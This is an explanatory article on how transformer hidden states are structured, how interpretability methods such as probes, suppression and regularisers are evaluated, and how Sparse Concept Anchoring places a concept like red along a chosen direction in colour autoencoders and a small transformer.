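# Structuring and regularising the internal representations of transformers

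## Hidden states and why their structure matters

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given some text, a transformer computes how likely each possible next word is. To do this, it turns each word or word fragment into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which hold the information the model has extracted from the text so far. Ordinary training adjusts the network to predict well and does not otherwise constrain how the hidden states are organised. The fact that a passage is a legal text, for example, is encoded somewhere in them, mixed with other information, and its location is unknown until someone looks for it. Researchers have tried to structure hidden states in two broad ways. Some add constraints to training so that concepts are encoded in places chosen beforehand, or at least kept separate from one another. Others decompose the hidden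 states of a trained model into parts that a person can name.

### From text to hidden states

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Weights are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. The model looks up a vector for each token, which in gpt-oss-120b is a list of 2,880 numbers. A vector is also an arrow in a space of 2,880 dimensions, so it has a direction, and we can measure the angle between two vectors.

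The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block takes a weighted mix of information from the current token and the tokens before it, which is how the vector for "bank" can come to reflect an earlier "river". The feed-forward block works on one token's vector at a time. Neither block overwrites anything. Each computes a vector and adds it to what is already there, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write in two steps:

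x_mid = x_old + Attention(x_old and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

This running sum is called the residual stream. Later authors usually credit this view of transformers to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A token's hidden state at a given layer is the value of the sum at that point. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore gives gpt-oss-120b 36,000 hidden states, one for every token after every layer. Other open models have similar proportions. The 18 in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) have 24 to 80 layers and hidden states of 2,880 to 8,192 numbers.

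After the last layer comes the output layer, a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The score of a candidate token y is the dot product of the final hidden state h with that token's row:

score(y) = h · W_y

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final hidden state is the sum of the first token vector and what each later block added, each score is exactly the sum of their separate contributions.

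Nothing in this arrangement ties a concept to a particular entry of the vector, and prediction alone does not determine how a model lays out its representations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with word vectors in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the weights that come next by its inverse, we get an identical model with completely different entries. They count the residual stream among the representations with this freedom. There is less freedom inside the feed-forward blocks, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. This gives the individual entries there, the neurons, some tendency to line up with meaningful properties. The output layer also has some freedom, because subtracting the same vector from every row of W changes no prediction. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use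 this fact in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*.

### Features, superposition and interference

A concept, in what follows, is something a person can name, such as "legal text" or "red". A feature is a pattern in the hidden states that the model or an analyst treats as one unit. The working assumption in most of this field is that features are directions, so that a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum

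h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of feature 1 and f₁ is how strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The assumption has limits. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, collect cases in trained language models where a quantity runs along a curve or a concept fills several dimensions.

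A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model could plausibly use many more features than that. It can still store them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes less interference when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

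When they do, the effect is interference, and three features in a plane are enough to show it. Take three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of any two of the feature directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ is −0.5. The readout of feature 1 from a hidden state h is the dot product h · w₁, which equals f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃. Raising feature 1 by 1 raises its own readout by 1 and lowers the readouts of features 2 and 3 by 0.5 each, although those features haven't changed.

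Shi and colleagues point out that if features are never negative and only one is active, setting negative readouts to zero recovers all three feature strengths exactly. But when features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. When all three are equally strong, the arrows cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this state from one with no active features.

No cleverer arrangement avoids the overlap. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, a classical result known as the Welch bound puts the largest overlap, ignoring sign, at no less than

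√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, this bound is exactly 0.5. It can be much lower in high dimensions, and would be only about 0.018 for 100,000 directions in the 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss-120b. A single overlap of that size is negligible, but problems could arise if many of them add up, or if a few pairs of directions lie much closer together than they need to.

Such close pairs are sometimes useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which words occur in Wikipedia passages. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. This kind of interference carries information about the data, so a constraint that forces all features apart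 may remove information the model was using.

Superposition is also distinct from polysemanticity, though the two are easy to confuse. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but a rotation can produce them too. Suppose two features each lie along a different neuron's axis. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere.

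### Reading and changing a hidden state

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a concept from hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the concept, but the model may not use that information.

Steering means changing a model's output by changing its hidden states while it runs, for instance by adding a multiple of a feature's direction.

Suppression is the special case that removes a concept and leaves the weights alone. For a hidden state z and a concept direction v of length 1, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, write it as

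z' = z − (z · v)v

The dot product measures how much of v is in z, and the formula subtracts that much. What remains is perpendicular to v.

Ablation removes a component, such as a dimension or a weight, by setting it to zero or another constant. If the component is a weight, the change is permanent.

The three arrows show why the arrangement of features matters. Suppose only feature 2 is active, so that z = w₂, and someone suppresses feature 1 as a precaution. Ideally this would change nothing, because feature 1 is inactive. But z · w₁ is −0.5, so the formula gives z' = (0, 0.866), and the readout of feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.75. If the two directions were perpendicular, the readout would stay at 1. Intervening on one concept can therefore alter others whose directions are not perpendicular to it.

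### The training objective

Most methods that act during training change what the training minimises. The general form is

total loss = task loss + λ₁Ω₁ + λ₂Ω₂ + …

For a language model that predicts the next token, the task loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Each Ω is a regulariser, a number computed from the hidden states (or sometimes the weights) that gets smaller as they get closer to having the desired property. Each λ is a coefficient that the experimenter sets.

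The weight λ sets the trade-off between structure and prediction. With λ = 0.1, a change to the network that lowers Ω by 1 reduces the total loss as long as it raises the task loss by less than 0.1. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, while a very large λ produces a network that has low Ω but predicts badly. The right value depends on the scale of Ω and on the model, so in practice people search for it, and some vary it during training.

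In a simple example from Elhage and colleagues, Ω is the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. This penalty eliminates superposition in their toy networks by forcing out the less important features, but it also raises the task loss. They expected a large increase in loss in a real language model with a fixed number of neurons, because many of its features are extremely rare and superposition lets it keep them.

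### What distinguishes the methods

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the built-in methods into five families by mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) divides the wider field by whether researchers intervene before, during or after training. Four largely independent decisions matter most when choosing a method.

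One choice is whether to arrange named concepts or the general geometry of the hidden states. Named concepts need labels, though the amount varies widely. Fraser and Wielopolski labelled fewer than 0.1% of their training examples for each concept, in small networks that reconstruct colours. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that annotated more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts. General properties, such as isotropy (hidden states spread evenly over all directions), need no labels, but the resulting structure may not match anything a person can name.

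A soft penalty can encourage a structure, or the architecture can force it. A penalty can be outweighed by the task loss on any given input, while an architectural constraint always holds. Fraser and Wielopolski use both. Their network rescales every hidden vector to length 1, and a penalty pushes the vectors of different examples apart. A concept bottleneck, which makes predictions pass through scores for named concepts, is also an architectural constraint. Such constraints fix only how the network computes its output, so a variable labelled "sports" may still carry hidden information about gender, an example from Madsen and colleagues.

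The stage at which a method is applied affects both how well it works and how much compute it needs. Madsen and colleagues favour pretraining, the long first phase on general text, because it shapes representations as they form, whereas fine-tuning has to rearrange existing ones. Fraser and Wielopolski add that networks lose plasticity early in training. However, the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, and few groups can repeat a run of that size to test a regulariser. Fine-tuning needs much less compute, and decomposing a frozen model requires no change to its weights.

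The remaining decision is which layers and token positions to constrain. Structure at layer 10 does not guarantee structure at layer 20, because every layer in between adds to the residual stream. Madsen and colleagues put their concept layer after the last transformer layer, so only the output layer follows it. This lets them split each word's score exactly into contributions from concepts and a remainder, but it puts no such direct constraint on the earlier layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that only the last token position has access to the whole input, because attention in these models looks only backwards. That position may therefore be the right place to constrain a property of the whole prompt, while a property that can change from word to word needs a constraint at every position.

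### Building structure in or finding it afterwards

Building structure into a model during training avoids having to search for it later. If training has put a concept along a known direction, an operator can suppress it immediately. Elhage and colleagues note that interference also helps people who try to train models without superposition, because features that interfere with each other raise the loss. In a finished model, any overlap between features is already fixed. Madsen and colleagues go further, arguing that nothing in standard training encourages representations that decompose into meaningful units, so methods that look for such units afterwards are trying to recover something training never created. They point out that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite hidden states in terms of a large learned dictionary of directions, produce different dictionaries from different random seeds.

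Analysing a model after training doesn't interfere with the training, so it can't make the model perform worse. It also works on models that already exist, and it can find features that nobody thought to name, which matters if the worry is about behaviour nobody foresaw. But the analyst does not know how many features there are to find, and searching a large model takes a lot of computation. Elhage and colleagues also describe a middle course, in which training reduces superposition without eliminating it and so makes the later search easier.

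The strength of the performance argument depends on how much built-in structure limits a model or complicates its training. Gao and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of expressive capacity or the extra supervision needed when representations have to match human concepts. Madsen and colleagues, who develop such models at Guide Labs, report only a small penalty that stayed constant over three orders of magnitude of training compute. Their result is compatible with the large penalty that Elhage and colleagues expected in 2022, because that estimate was for removing superposition from a network's neurons altogether, a much bigger change than adding a concept layer before the output.

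## Tests to fix before changing a model

How much added structure seems to degrade a model depends on the metric and the model we compare it with, so it is safest to choose both before training starts. A regulariser has a weight λ to tune and usually a choice of layers, and someone who tries twenty settings before picking a metric will probably find a setting that looks good on at least one metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists hand-picked examples and missing baselines among the recurring weaknesses of interpretability research.

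### Task cost

The first thing to record is the loss on text the model did not see in training, usually reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 1.466 gives a perplexity of about 4.3, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens and are tested on the same text. An average over all tokens can hide the fact that a model has lost a rarely used skill, so it is also worth running benchmarks of specific abilities.

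Deciding which unstructured model should serve as the baseline is harder. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories and limited most of them to a few active neurons at a time. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block and keeps at most 8 of them active for each token. An ordinary, "dense" model reaches about the same loss with only 1,024 neurons per block, while a dense model with 8,192 per block predicts better than the sparse one. Whether sparsity appears to worsen prediction therefore depends on which dense model is the baseline.

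The choice of dense baseline also changes how much the method seems to improve interpretability. On an automated score where guessing gives 0.5, the sparse model gets 0.866, the loss-matched model 0.605 and the width-matched model 0.667. Roughly a quarter of the gain over the loss-matched model could therefore come from width alone, although the confidence intervals of the two dense scores overlap. Matching loss tests whether structure makes a model of a given quality easier to interpret, while matching width isolates the effect of the constraint.

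Someone with a fixed training budget needs to compare models trained with the same amount of compute. Madsen and colleagues trained four to six model sizes at each compute budget, giving the smaller models more text so that every run used about the same compute. They fitted one curve to the losses of models with their concept layer and another to the losses of models without it, then compared the curves' lowest points. Matching by parameter count would have been misleading because the concept layer has a fixed number of concepts, so its share of the parameters falls from about 89% when the transformer has 10 million parameters to about 4% when it has 8 billion.

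They also compared their finished 8-billion-parameter model with other open models of similar size. It came within about 10% of those models' average benchmark performance, though they had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison helps anyone deciding whether to use the model, but it can't isolate how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the other models also differ in their data and training recipes.

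### Legibility

The automated interpretability score measures how well a short description predicts when a neuron or feature is active. Korznikov and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. They drew 100 neurons at random.
2. For each neuron, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) read the passages that activated it most strongly and wrote a description.
3. Using only the description, the same language model classified 20 other passages, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not.
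4. The score is the average accuracy over the 100 neurons.

The passages in steps 2 and 3 must not overlap, or a description could score well by repeating details of the examples. The standard pipeline described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses 15 passages to write each description and 14 different ones to test it. The test set also includes weaker activations, because a description that fits only the strongest examples may miss much of what a neuron does.

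A high score can still result from the design of the test. In a variant called fuzzing, some words in the passages are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked words fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for features of the small language model GPT-2. The inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average, and the active ones had 1.9. A rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive passages and ignored the description reached an accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. The level of such a score clearly means little by itself, although Chen did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Chen advises reporting the score next to that of the best rule that ignores the description, and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled between features.

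Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the model writing the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices changed the scores of sparse autoencoder features more than the autoencoder's architecture did. Detection, the version without marks that Korznikov and colleagues used, was the most stable of the four metrics tested. Even so, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another only about as much as expected by chance. An average over many neurons is therefore safer to rely on than a list of the best ones, and both models in a comparison should go through the same pipeline.

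People can check the automated score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, dropped the descriptions. They looked at five passages, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick out the fifth. They were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Their accuracy on each of the 56 features correlated at 0.85 with that of a language model doing the same task. People new to the field might do worse than these researchers did.

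In a naming study, several people name a feature independently, and researchers measure how often they agree. Madsen and colleagues showed their own concept library to human annotators. Barez and colleagues suggest the more demanding test of whether people predict the model's behaviour better with an explanation than without one. None of these tests shows that the model uses the feature.

### Presence and use

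An accurate linear probe may be reading information that later layers don't use, or it may have learned something that only correlates with the concept. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess-playing transformers in which probes on an untrained network scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player could still castle. Castling rights depend heavily on how far the game has gone, which the untrained network's hidden states already reflected.

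Control tasks guard against a related problem, a probe flexible enough to learn almost anything. The experimenter assigns random labels to the inputs, trains the same kind of probe on them and subtracts:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scores 96% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its high accuracy is due more to the probe's ability to learn arbitrary labels than to what the hidden states encode.

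A low score does not show that a concept is absent, either. Suppose a number stores two rare features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each. When the features rarely occur together, setting negative readouts to zero does much better, as it did with the three arrows.

If a method assigns a concept to particular dimensions, researchers have to test for the concept both in those dimensions alone and in what remains after their removal. The second test must use a new probe. A probe trained before the removal gives the same answer for every input once the direction it reads is suppressed, even if a perfect copy of the concept survives elsewhere. A new probe can find that copy. Researchers can then remove the new probe's direction too and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.

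Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses the information a probe finds, by removing that information and measuring the change in the model's output. Barez and colleagues warn that either result can mislead. Performance may drop because the removal damaged other concepts, or stay the same because the model has a second copy of the information. Evidence that a concept is present can be enough for a monitor that only has to flag it, but anyone who wants to control the model through that concept needs evidence that the model uses it.

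### Causal tests

A causal test changes the concept in the hidden states and measures the change in the output, both on the target behaviour and on behaviours that should stay the same. Barez and colleagues define

necessity = 1 − (performance after removal / performance before)

specificity = size of the target effect / sum of the sizes of all measured effects

Necessity is 1 if removal eliminates the behaviour and 0 if removal has no effect on it. With one target and one control behaviour, an edit that affects both equally has a specificity of 0.5.

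A removal test can miss a concept that the model stores twice, so it helps to run a transplant as well. For example, the experimenter can take the component along a legal concept's direction from the hidden states for a legal text, put it into those for a recipe and check whether legal terms become more likely.

A useful explanation should also predict the result of an edit. Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement compares the predicted and observed changes in the score of an output token:

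|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance. The prediction has to come from the explanation alone, before anyone runs the edited model. This is easy at the end of a network. Removing a direction v of length 1 from the final hidden state h changes the score of token y by exactly −(h · v)(v · W_y). At layer 10 the same formula covers only what v contributes directly to the output. The later layers also respond to the edit and may amplify it or cancel it.

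An edit is a valid test only if it produces a kind of state that training covered. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". When they set a neuron that responds to hunger to −5 times its activation, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of "spin", "point" and "wonder" rose. This is good evidence that the neuron matters. But the network sets negative activations to zero, so the neuron could never have had that value during training. The rise of "spin" may only show how the model reacts to an impossible state.

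Setting that neuron to zero would be a safer edit, because it is inactive on most text. But if the component along some direction ranges from 4 to 9 on real text, setting it to zero takes it outside that range, and replacing it with its average would be more sensible.

An explanation can meet both conditions and still give a concept the wrong name. Madsen and colleagues therefore separately require that the description be accurate and that the explained parts account for enough of the prediction.

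### Controls

Almost any edit to a hidden state does some damage, so the causal test needs a comparison with random directions. Removing a random direction is too weak a control. In 2,880 dimensions, such a direction holds on average only 1/2,880 of a hidden state's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control moves the hidden state in a random direction by the same distance as the real edit.

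Another control is to run the same tests on a concept the regulariser didn't target. If the method targets "legal text" and "medical text" becomes just as easy to isolate, training may have made concepts more separable in general, or the test may be too lenient. Testing "legal text" in a model trained without the regulariser (λ = 0) shows how much of the structure appears without it.

Random seeds can affect automated interpretability scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one sparse autoencoder five times and concluded that a difference of less than about 0.016 between two single scores could be noise. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders fitted to untrained networks often score about as well as those fitted to trained ones, which is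 a reason to include untrained networks in the tests.

Scores vary more when a model is retrained than when it is only rescored. When Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design from three seeds each, a different variant scored best for each seed on several metrics. Korznikov and colleagues trained all 35 of their models from the same seed, so the confidence interval around their 0.866 includes variation from sampling neurons but not variation between training runs.

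### A worked scorecard

Suppose a regulariser trains a model to represent "legal text" along a chosen direction v at layer 10. Half of the test passages are legal, so a probe that guesses would be 50% accurate. To measure the model's use of v, the experimenter records the probability the model gives to legal terms just before they appear in contracts. All numbers in this example are invented, and each result is an average over three training seeds.

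| Test | Pass mark, set beforehand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against a compute-matched baseline | At most 0.02 higher | 2.81 against 2.80 | Pass |
| Automated interpretability of v | At least 0.80 | 0.91 (shuffled descriptions: 0.52) | Pass |
| Probe on v alone | At least 90% | 96% (random labels: 51%) | Pass |
| New probe after removing v | At most 60% | 93% | Fail |
| Probability of legal terms after removing v | Falls by at least half | 0.40 to 0.39 (random direction: also 0.39) | Fail |
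| Probability of medical terms in medical texts | Changes by at most 0.02 | 0.30 to 0.29 | Pass |
| Predicted against observed fall for legal terms | Within 0.05 | 0.35 against 0.01 | Fail |

Removing v has no more effect than an equally large random edit, and necessity is only 1 − 0.39/0.40 = 0.025. Someone who read only the first three rows would report a success, because the model predicts about as well as before, and v is easy to describe and tracks legal text almost perfectly.

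The prediction in the last row came from a correlation. In passages with no component along v, the model gave legal terms a probability of 0.05, so the experimenter expected removing that component to lower the probability from 0.40 to 0.05. The good result on medical terms means little, because the edit had almost no effect. Specificity is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, the same as for any edit that affects both subjects equally.

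The most likely explanation is that layer 10 learned to write a copy of the concept along v while the rest of the network kept using the original. The new probe's 93% fits this. A transplant would help show whether later layers ignore v or read both copies. Raising λ probably wouldn't help in either case, because the regulariser only rewards putting the concept on v, and the concept is already there.

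## Anchoring a concept to a chosen direction

Anchoring means choosing a direction for a concept before training and adding a term to the loss that pulls examples of the concept towards that direction. Sparse Concept Anchoring, the method of Fraser and Wielopolski, does this for a few concepts and lets training arrange the others. "Sparse" refers to the small number of labels.

The case for anchoring a concept during training rests partly on plasticity, a network's capacity to reorganise itself. Fraser and Wielopolski cite work on critical learning periods by Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019), which holds that networks form patterns of connection early on that later training can't easily reshape. If so, it should be easy to give a concept its place at the start and harder to move it once the network has built other structure around it. The argument is plausible, but the experiments described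 below don't test it, because every network in them had the constraints from the beginning and there is no late-anchored network for comparison.

### The losses

Fraser and Wielopolski developed the method on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The inputs are colours, each given as three numbers between 0 and 1 for the amounts of red, green and blue. An encoder turns each colour into a latent vector of four or five numbers, which stands in for a hidden state, and a decoder turns the vector back into a colour. The task loss is the squared difference between the original colour and the rebuilt one.

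The network rescales every latent vector z to length 1, so only its direction can carry information, and the dot product of two latent vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Fixing the length removes one degree of freedom, so a colour described by three numbers needs at least four latent numbers.

For a batch of B examples, the separation penalty, which pushes the vectors apart, is

Ω_separate = (1 / (B(B − 1))) × the sum over all pairs i ≠ j of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰

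Because of the exponent, the penalty pushes apart only near-duplicates, and related colours can stay close. Two vectors 8 degrees apart have a dot product of about 0.99, which gives a penalty of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 18 degrees the dot product is about 0.95 and the penalty is 0.006. At 26 degrees the penalty is practically zero. Since 100 is even, the formula also penalises vectors that point in almost opposite directions.

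Four more terms deal with the concepts themselves. The chosen direction is v, which is (1, 0, 0, 0) in the example. The last column gives each term's value for the latent vector z = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0).

| Term | Formula | Applies to | Value for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − z · v | Labelled examples | 0.2 |
| Subspace, for dimensions 1 and 2 | z₃² + z₄² | Labelled examples | 0 |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, z · v) | All examples | 0.8 |
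| Anti-subspace, for dimension 1 | z₁² | All examples | 0.64 |

The anchor loss is 0 when z lies on v, 1 when it is perpendicular and 2 when it points the opposite way. The vector z is 37 degrees from v, so its anchor loss is 0.2. If a training step rotates it to (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0), the loss falls to 0.04. The subspace loss suits concepts that need more than one dimension, such as hue, which is circular. It penalises labelled examples only for leaving certain dimensions, so they can lie anywhere within them. The two repulsive terms need no labels because they push everything away.

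Applied to z, the suppression formula gives

z' = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) − 0.8 × (1, 0, 0, 0) = (0, 0.6, 0, 0)

The result has length 0.6, but the decoder has only received vectors of length 1. An example exactly on the anchor becomes the zero vector, and the decoder outputs whatever colour its bias terms produce. Suppression moves z by 0.8. If the decoder is roughly linear, the squared error should grow with the square of that distance, so this colour should have 0.64 times the squared error of pure red.

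Fraser and Wielopolski also describe gentler edits. One leaves a vector unchanged if its alignment with v is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it removes a share of the component along v that grows with the alignment. With a threshold of 0.5 and a linear increase, the share for z is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 60%, which leaves (0.32, 0.6, 0, 0). Another edit rotates the vector away from v until the alignment falls to a chosen value. For a value of 0.5, this gives (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0), which still has length 1, like the vectors the decoder was trained on.

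### Clearing a dimension before filling it

The anchor loss brings red to the first dimension but doesn't keep other colours away from it. The repulsive terms do, but they also push red away. In the colour experiments, pure red has its label only 8% of the time, so repulsion acts on it far more often than attraction.

A short calculation shows how badly this can go. Let c be the alignment z · v of pure red, λₐ the weight of the anchor loss and λₛ the weight of the anti-subspace loss. If every example counts equally and nothing else matters, the average loss on pure red is

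0.08 λₐ (1 − c) + λₛ c²

which is lowest at c = 0.04 λₐ/λₛ. With equal weights red would end up almost perpendicular to its own anchor. Full alignment needs an anchor weight 25 times the repulsion weight. The same calculation suggests one reason why similar colours might settle at intermediate positions, since the best c is proportional to how often a colour gets the label.

Fraser and Wielopolski handle the conflict by changing the loss weights over the 1,500 training steps. The repulsion (anti-subspace) loss is strong at first and empties the dimension. The anchor loss becomes dominant around step 200 and pulls red into the empty space, and by step 750 the anti-subspace weight is close to zero. In the simpler design without repulsion, the anchor weight peaks in the middle of training and then falls, so that the later steps mainly train the network to reconstruct colours.

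They found no good set of constant weights for any of their experiments. They tuned the schedules by hand, watching the latent vectors move during training. This is practical with a four-dimensional network that trains quickly, but it would be much harder with a large language model.

### Red in the colour autoencoder

The training data were 96,064 draws from a grid of 512 colours. Each time a colour came up, it received the label "red" with probability

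0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

where r, g and b are its amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red gets the label 8% of the time and an orange with r = 1, g = 0.5 and b = 0 about 0.8% of the time. The labels are therefore noisy as well as rare, which is meant to imitate automatic or inconsistent labelling of text. A run had 83 labels on average, or 0.09% of the draws.

The 0.09% figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because each colour came up nearly 190 times and, by the formula, about 30 of the 512 colours would get the label at least once. A language model's training data are far more varied and much less repetitive, so the figure is a poor guide to how many labels text would need.

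Fraser and Wielopolski trained two designs, each from 60 random seeds. The first, which they call the anchored architecture, has four latent dimensions and one hidden layer of 16 units on either side. It uses only attraction. Besides red, it pulls bright, saturated colours towards the first two dimensions, where the hues form a colour wheel. This uses about 108 more labels per run.

Suppressing red in this design raised the reconstruction error on red from 0.000 to 0.284. The errors on lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white stayed at 0.00. If the decoder had turned red into a middle grey, with all three amounts at 0.5, the error would have been

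(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/3 = 0.25

Fraser and Wielopolski call this a theoretical bound, but it is a guess about where the decoder ends up, and the measured error exceeds it. Red came out as a dark grey. The colour wheel was not essential. When red was the only anchored concept, suppression raised the error on red by 0.23 and still spared the other colours.

### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

For permanent removal, Fraser and Wielopolski ablated the first latent dimension by zeroing the weights that write to it and those that read from it. In the anchored design, this raised the error on red by 0.33 and on cyan by 0.34.

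The network had placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the opposite end of the same dimension, near (−1, 0, 0, 0), so deleting that dimension affects both colours. The plain suppression formula would also have affected cyan, because it removes the component along v whatever its sign. The experiments left cyan unaffected because they suppress only one side. In the detailed version of the formula, the strength depends on max(0, z · v), and the settings in *Experiment 2.4.1*, the notebook for this design, start the suppression at 90 degrees from the anchor. Suppression was therefore selective partly because of the edit, not only because of the training.

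The second design, the isolated architecture, adds two repulsive terms. One pushes all colours off the first dimension, and the other pushes them away from the "anti-red" direction, which clears cyan's end of that dimension without pushing red off it. In *Experiment 2.8*, an earlier notebook from the project, Fraser had also dropped a constraint that kept the hues in a plane, so they could move into other dimensions.

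Ablation in the isolated design raised the error on red to 0.343 and left the error on cyan at 0.00. Repulsion is the likely reason, but the isolated network also has five latent dimensions instead of four, and two hidden layers instead of one. The fifth dimension may have made it easier for cyan to move.

Ablation is less reliable than suppression because it acts before the network rescales the vector to length 1. Suppose the encoder's raw output for red is (1, 0.01, −0.02, 0, 0). Ablation leaves (0, 0.01, −0.02, 0, 0), and rescaling turns this into (0, 0.45, −0.89, 0, 0), so two tiny leftover values determine the whole vector. The predicted error of 1/3 is the expected error if the result is a random colour. The measured error, 0.343, is close to that, but it doesn't confirm that the colour is random, because turning red into black would also give exactly 1/3.

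The same example shows a weakness that Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge. The raw vector for red shrinks from length 1 to about 0.02 before the rescaling. Someone with access to the weights could look for inputs with unusually short raw vectors and learn which concept the developers had removed, which might help them restore it. Nobody knows yet whether such an attack would be practical.

### Differences between runs

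Red reached its intended place in all 60 runs of both designs, but the effects of the interventions varied more. Fraser and Wielopolski measure selectivity as the R² between the error on each colour and a power of its similarity to red, so a score of 1 means that similarity to red explains all the differences in error. The mean score was 0.95 for suppression in the anchored design (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.86 for ablation in the isolated design (standard deviation 0.15).

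The errors of 0.284 and 0.343 each come from a single run. Fraser and Wielopolski took the runs that no other run beat on selectivity, reconstruction and organisation together, and then picked the most selective. The selected runs have an R² of 0.99 and 0.98. This selection hardly matters for suppression, because the average run is nearly as good, but for ablation someone training one network should expect a worse result than the selected run. They derived the squared relationship for suppression from the geometry, but they observed the cubic one for ablation first and then looked for an explanation.

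Sending red to a chosen target during deletion may fix the variation in ablation. Fraser reported in 2026 that this removes the variation across seeds, in progress reports on the project's Manifund fundraising page, *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*. The result fits the example with the raw vector, since the tiny leftovers no longer determine where red goes.

### From colours to a transformer

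All the information in an autoencoder passes through a single latent vector. A transformer has no such bottleneck, so it wasn't obvious that anchoring would work there. In 2026 Fraser tried it on a small transformer, a simplified nGPT with four layers and 64-dimensional hidden states. nGPT keeps hidden states at length 1.

The model learned to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". Each of the 216 colours had its own token, and the model never received any colour's amounts of red, green and blue. Linear probes could still read those amounts from the hidden states of an unanchored model. The colours lay at arbitrary angles, nearly perpendicular to each of the 64 axes, as random directions in a space of that size usually are, so an unused axis was easy to find.

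Fraser anchored red to the first axis. The labels applied to whole equations and didn't identify which token was red, much as a document's label doesn't identify which words matter. About 0.12% of the equations had a label. Pure red accounted for 31% of these and the ten reddest colours for 85%.

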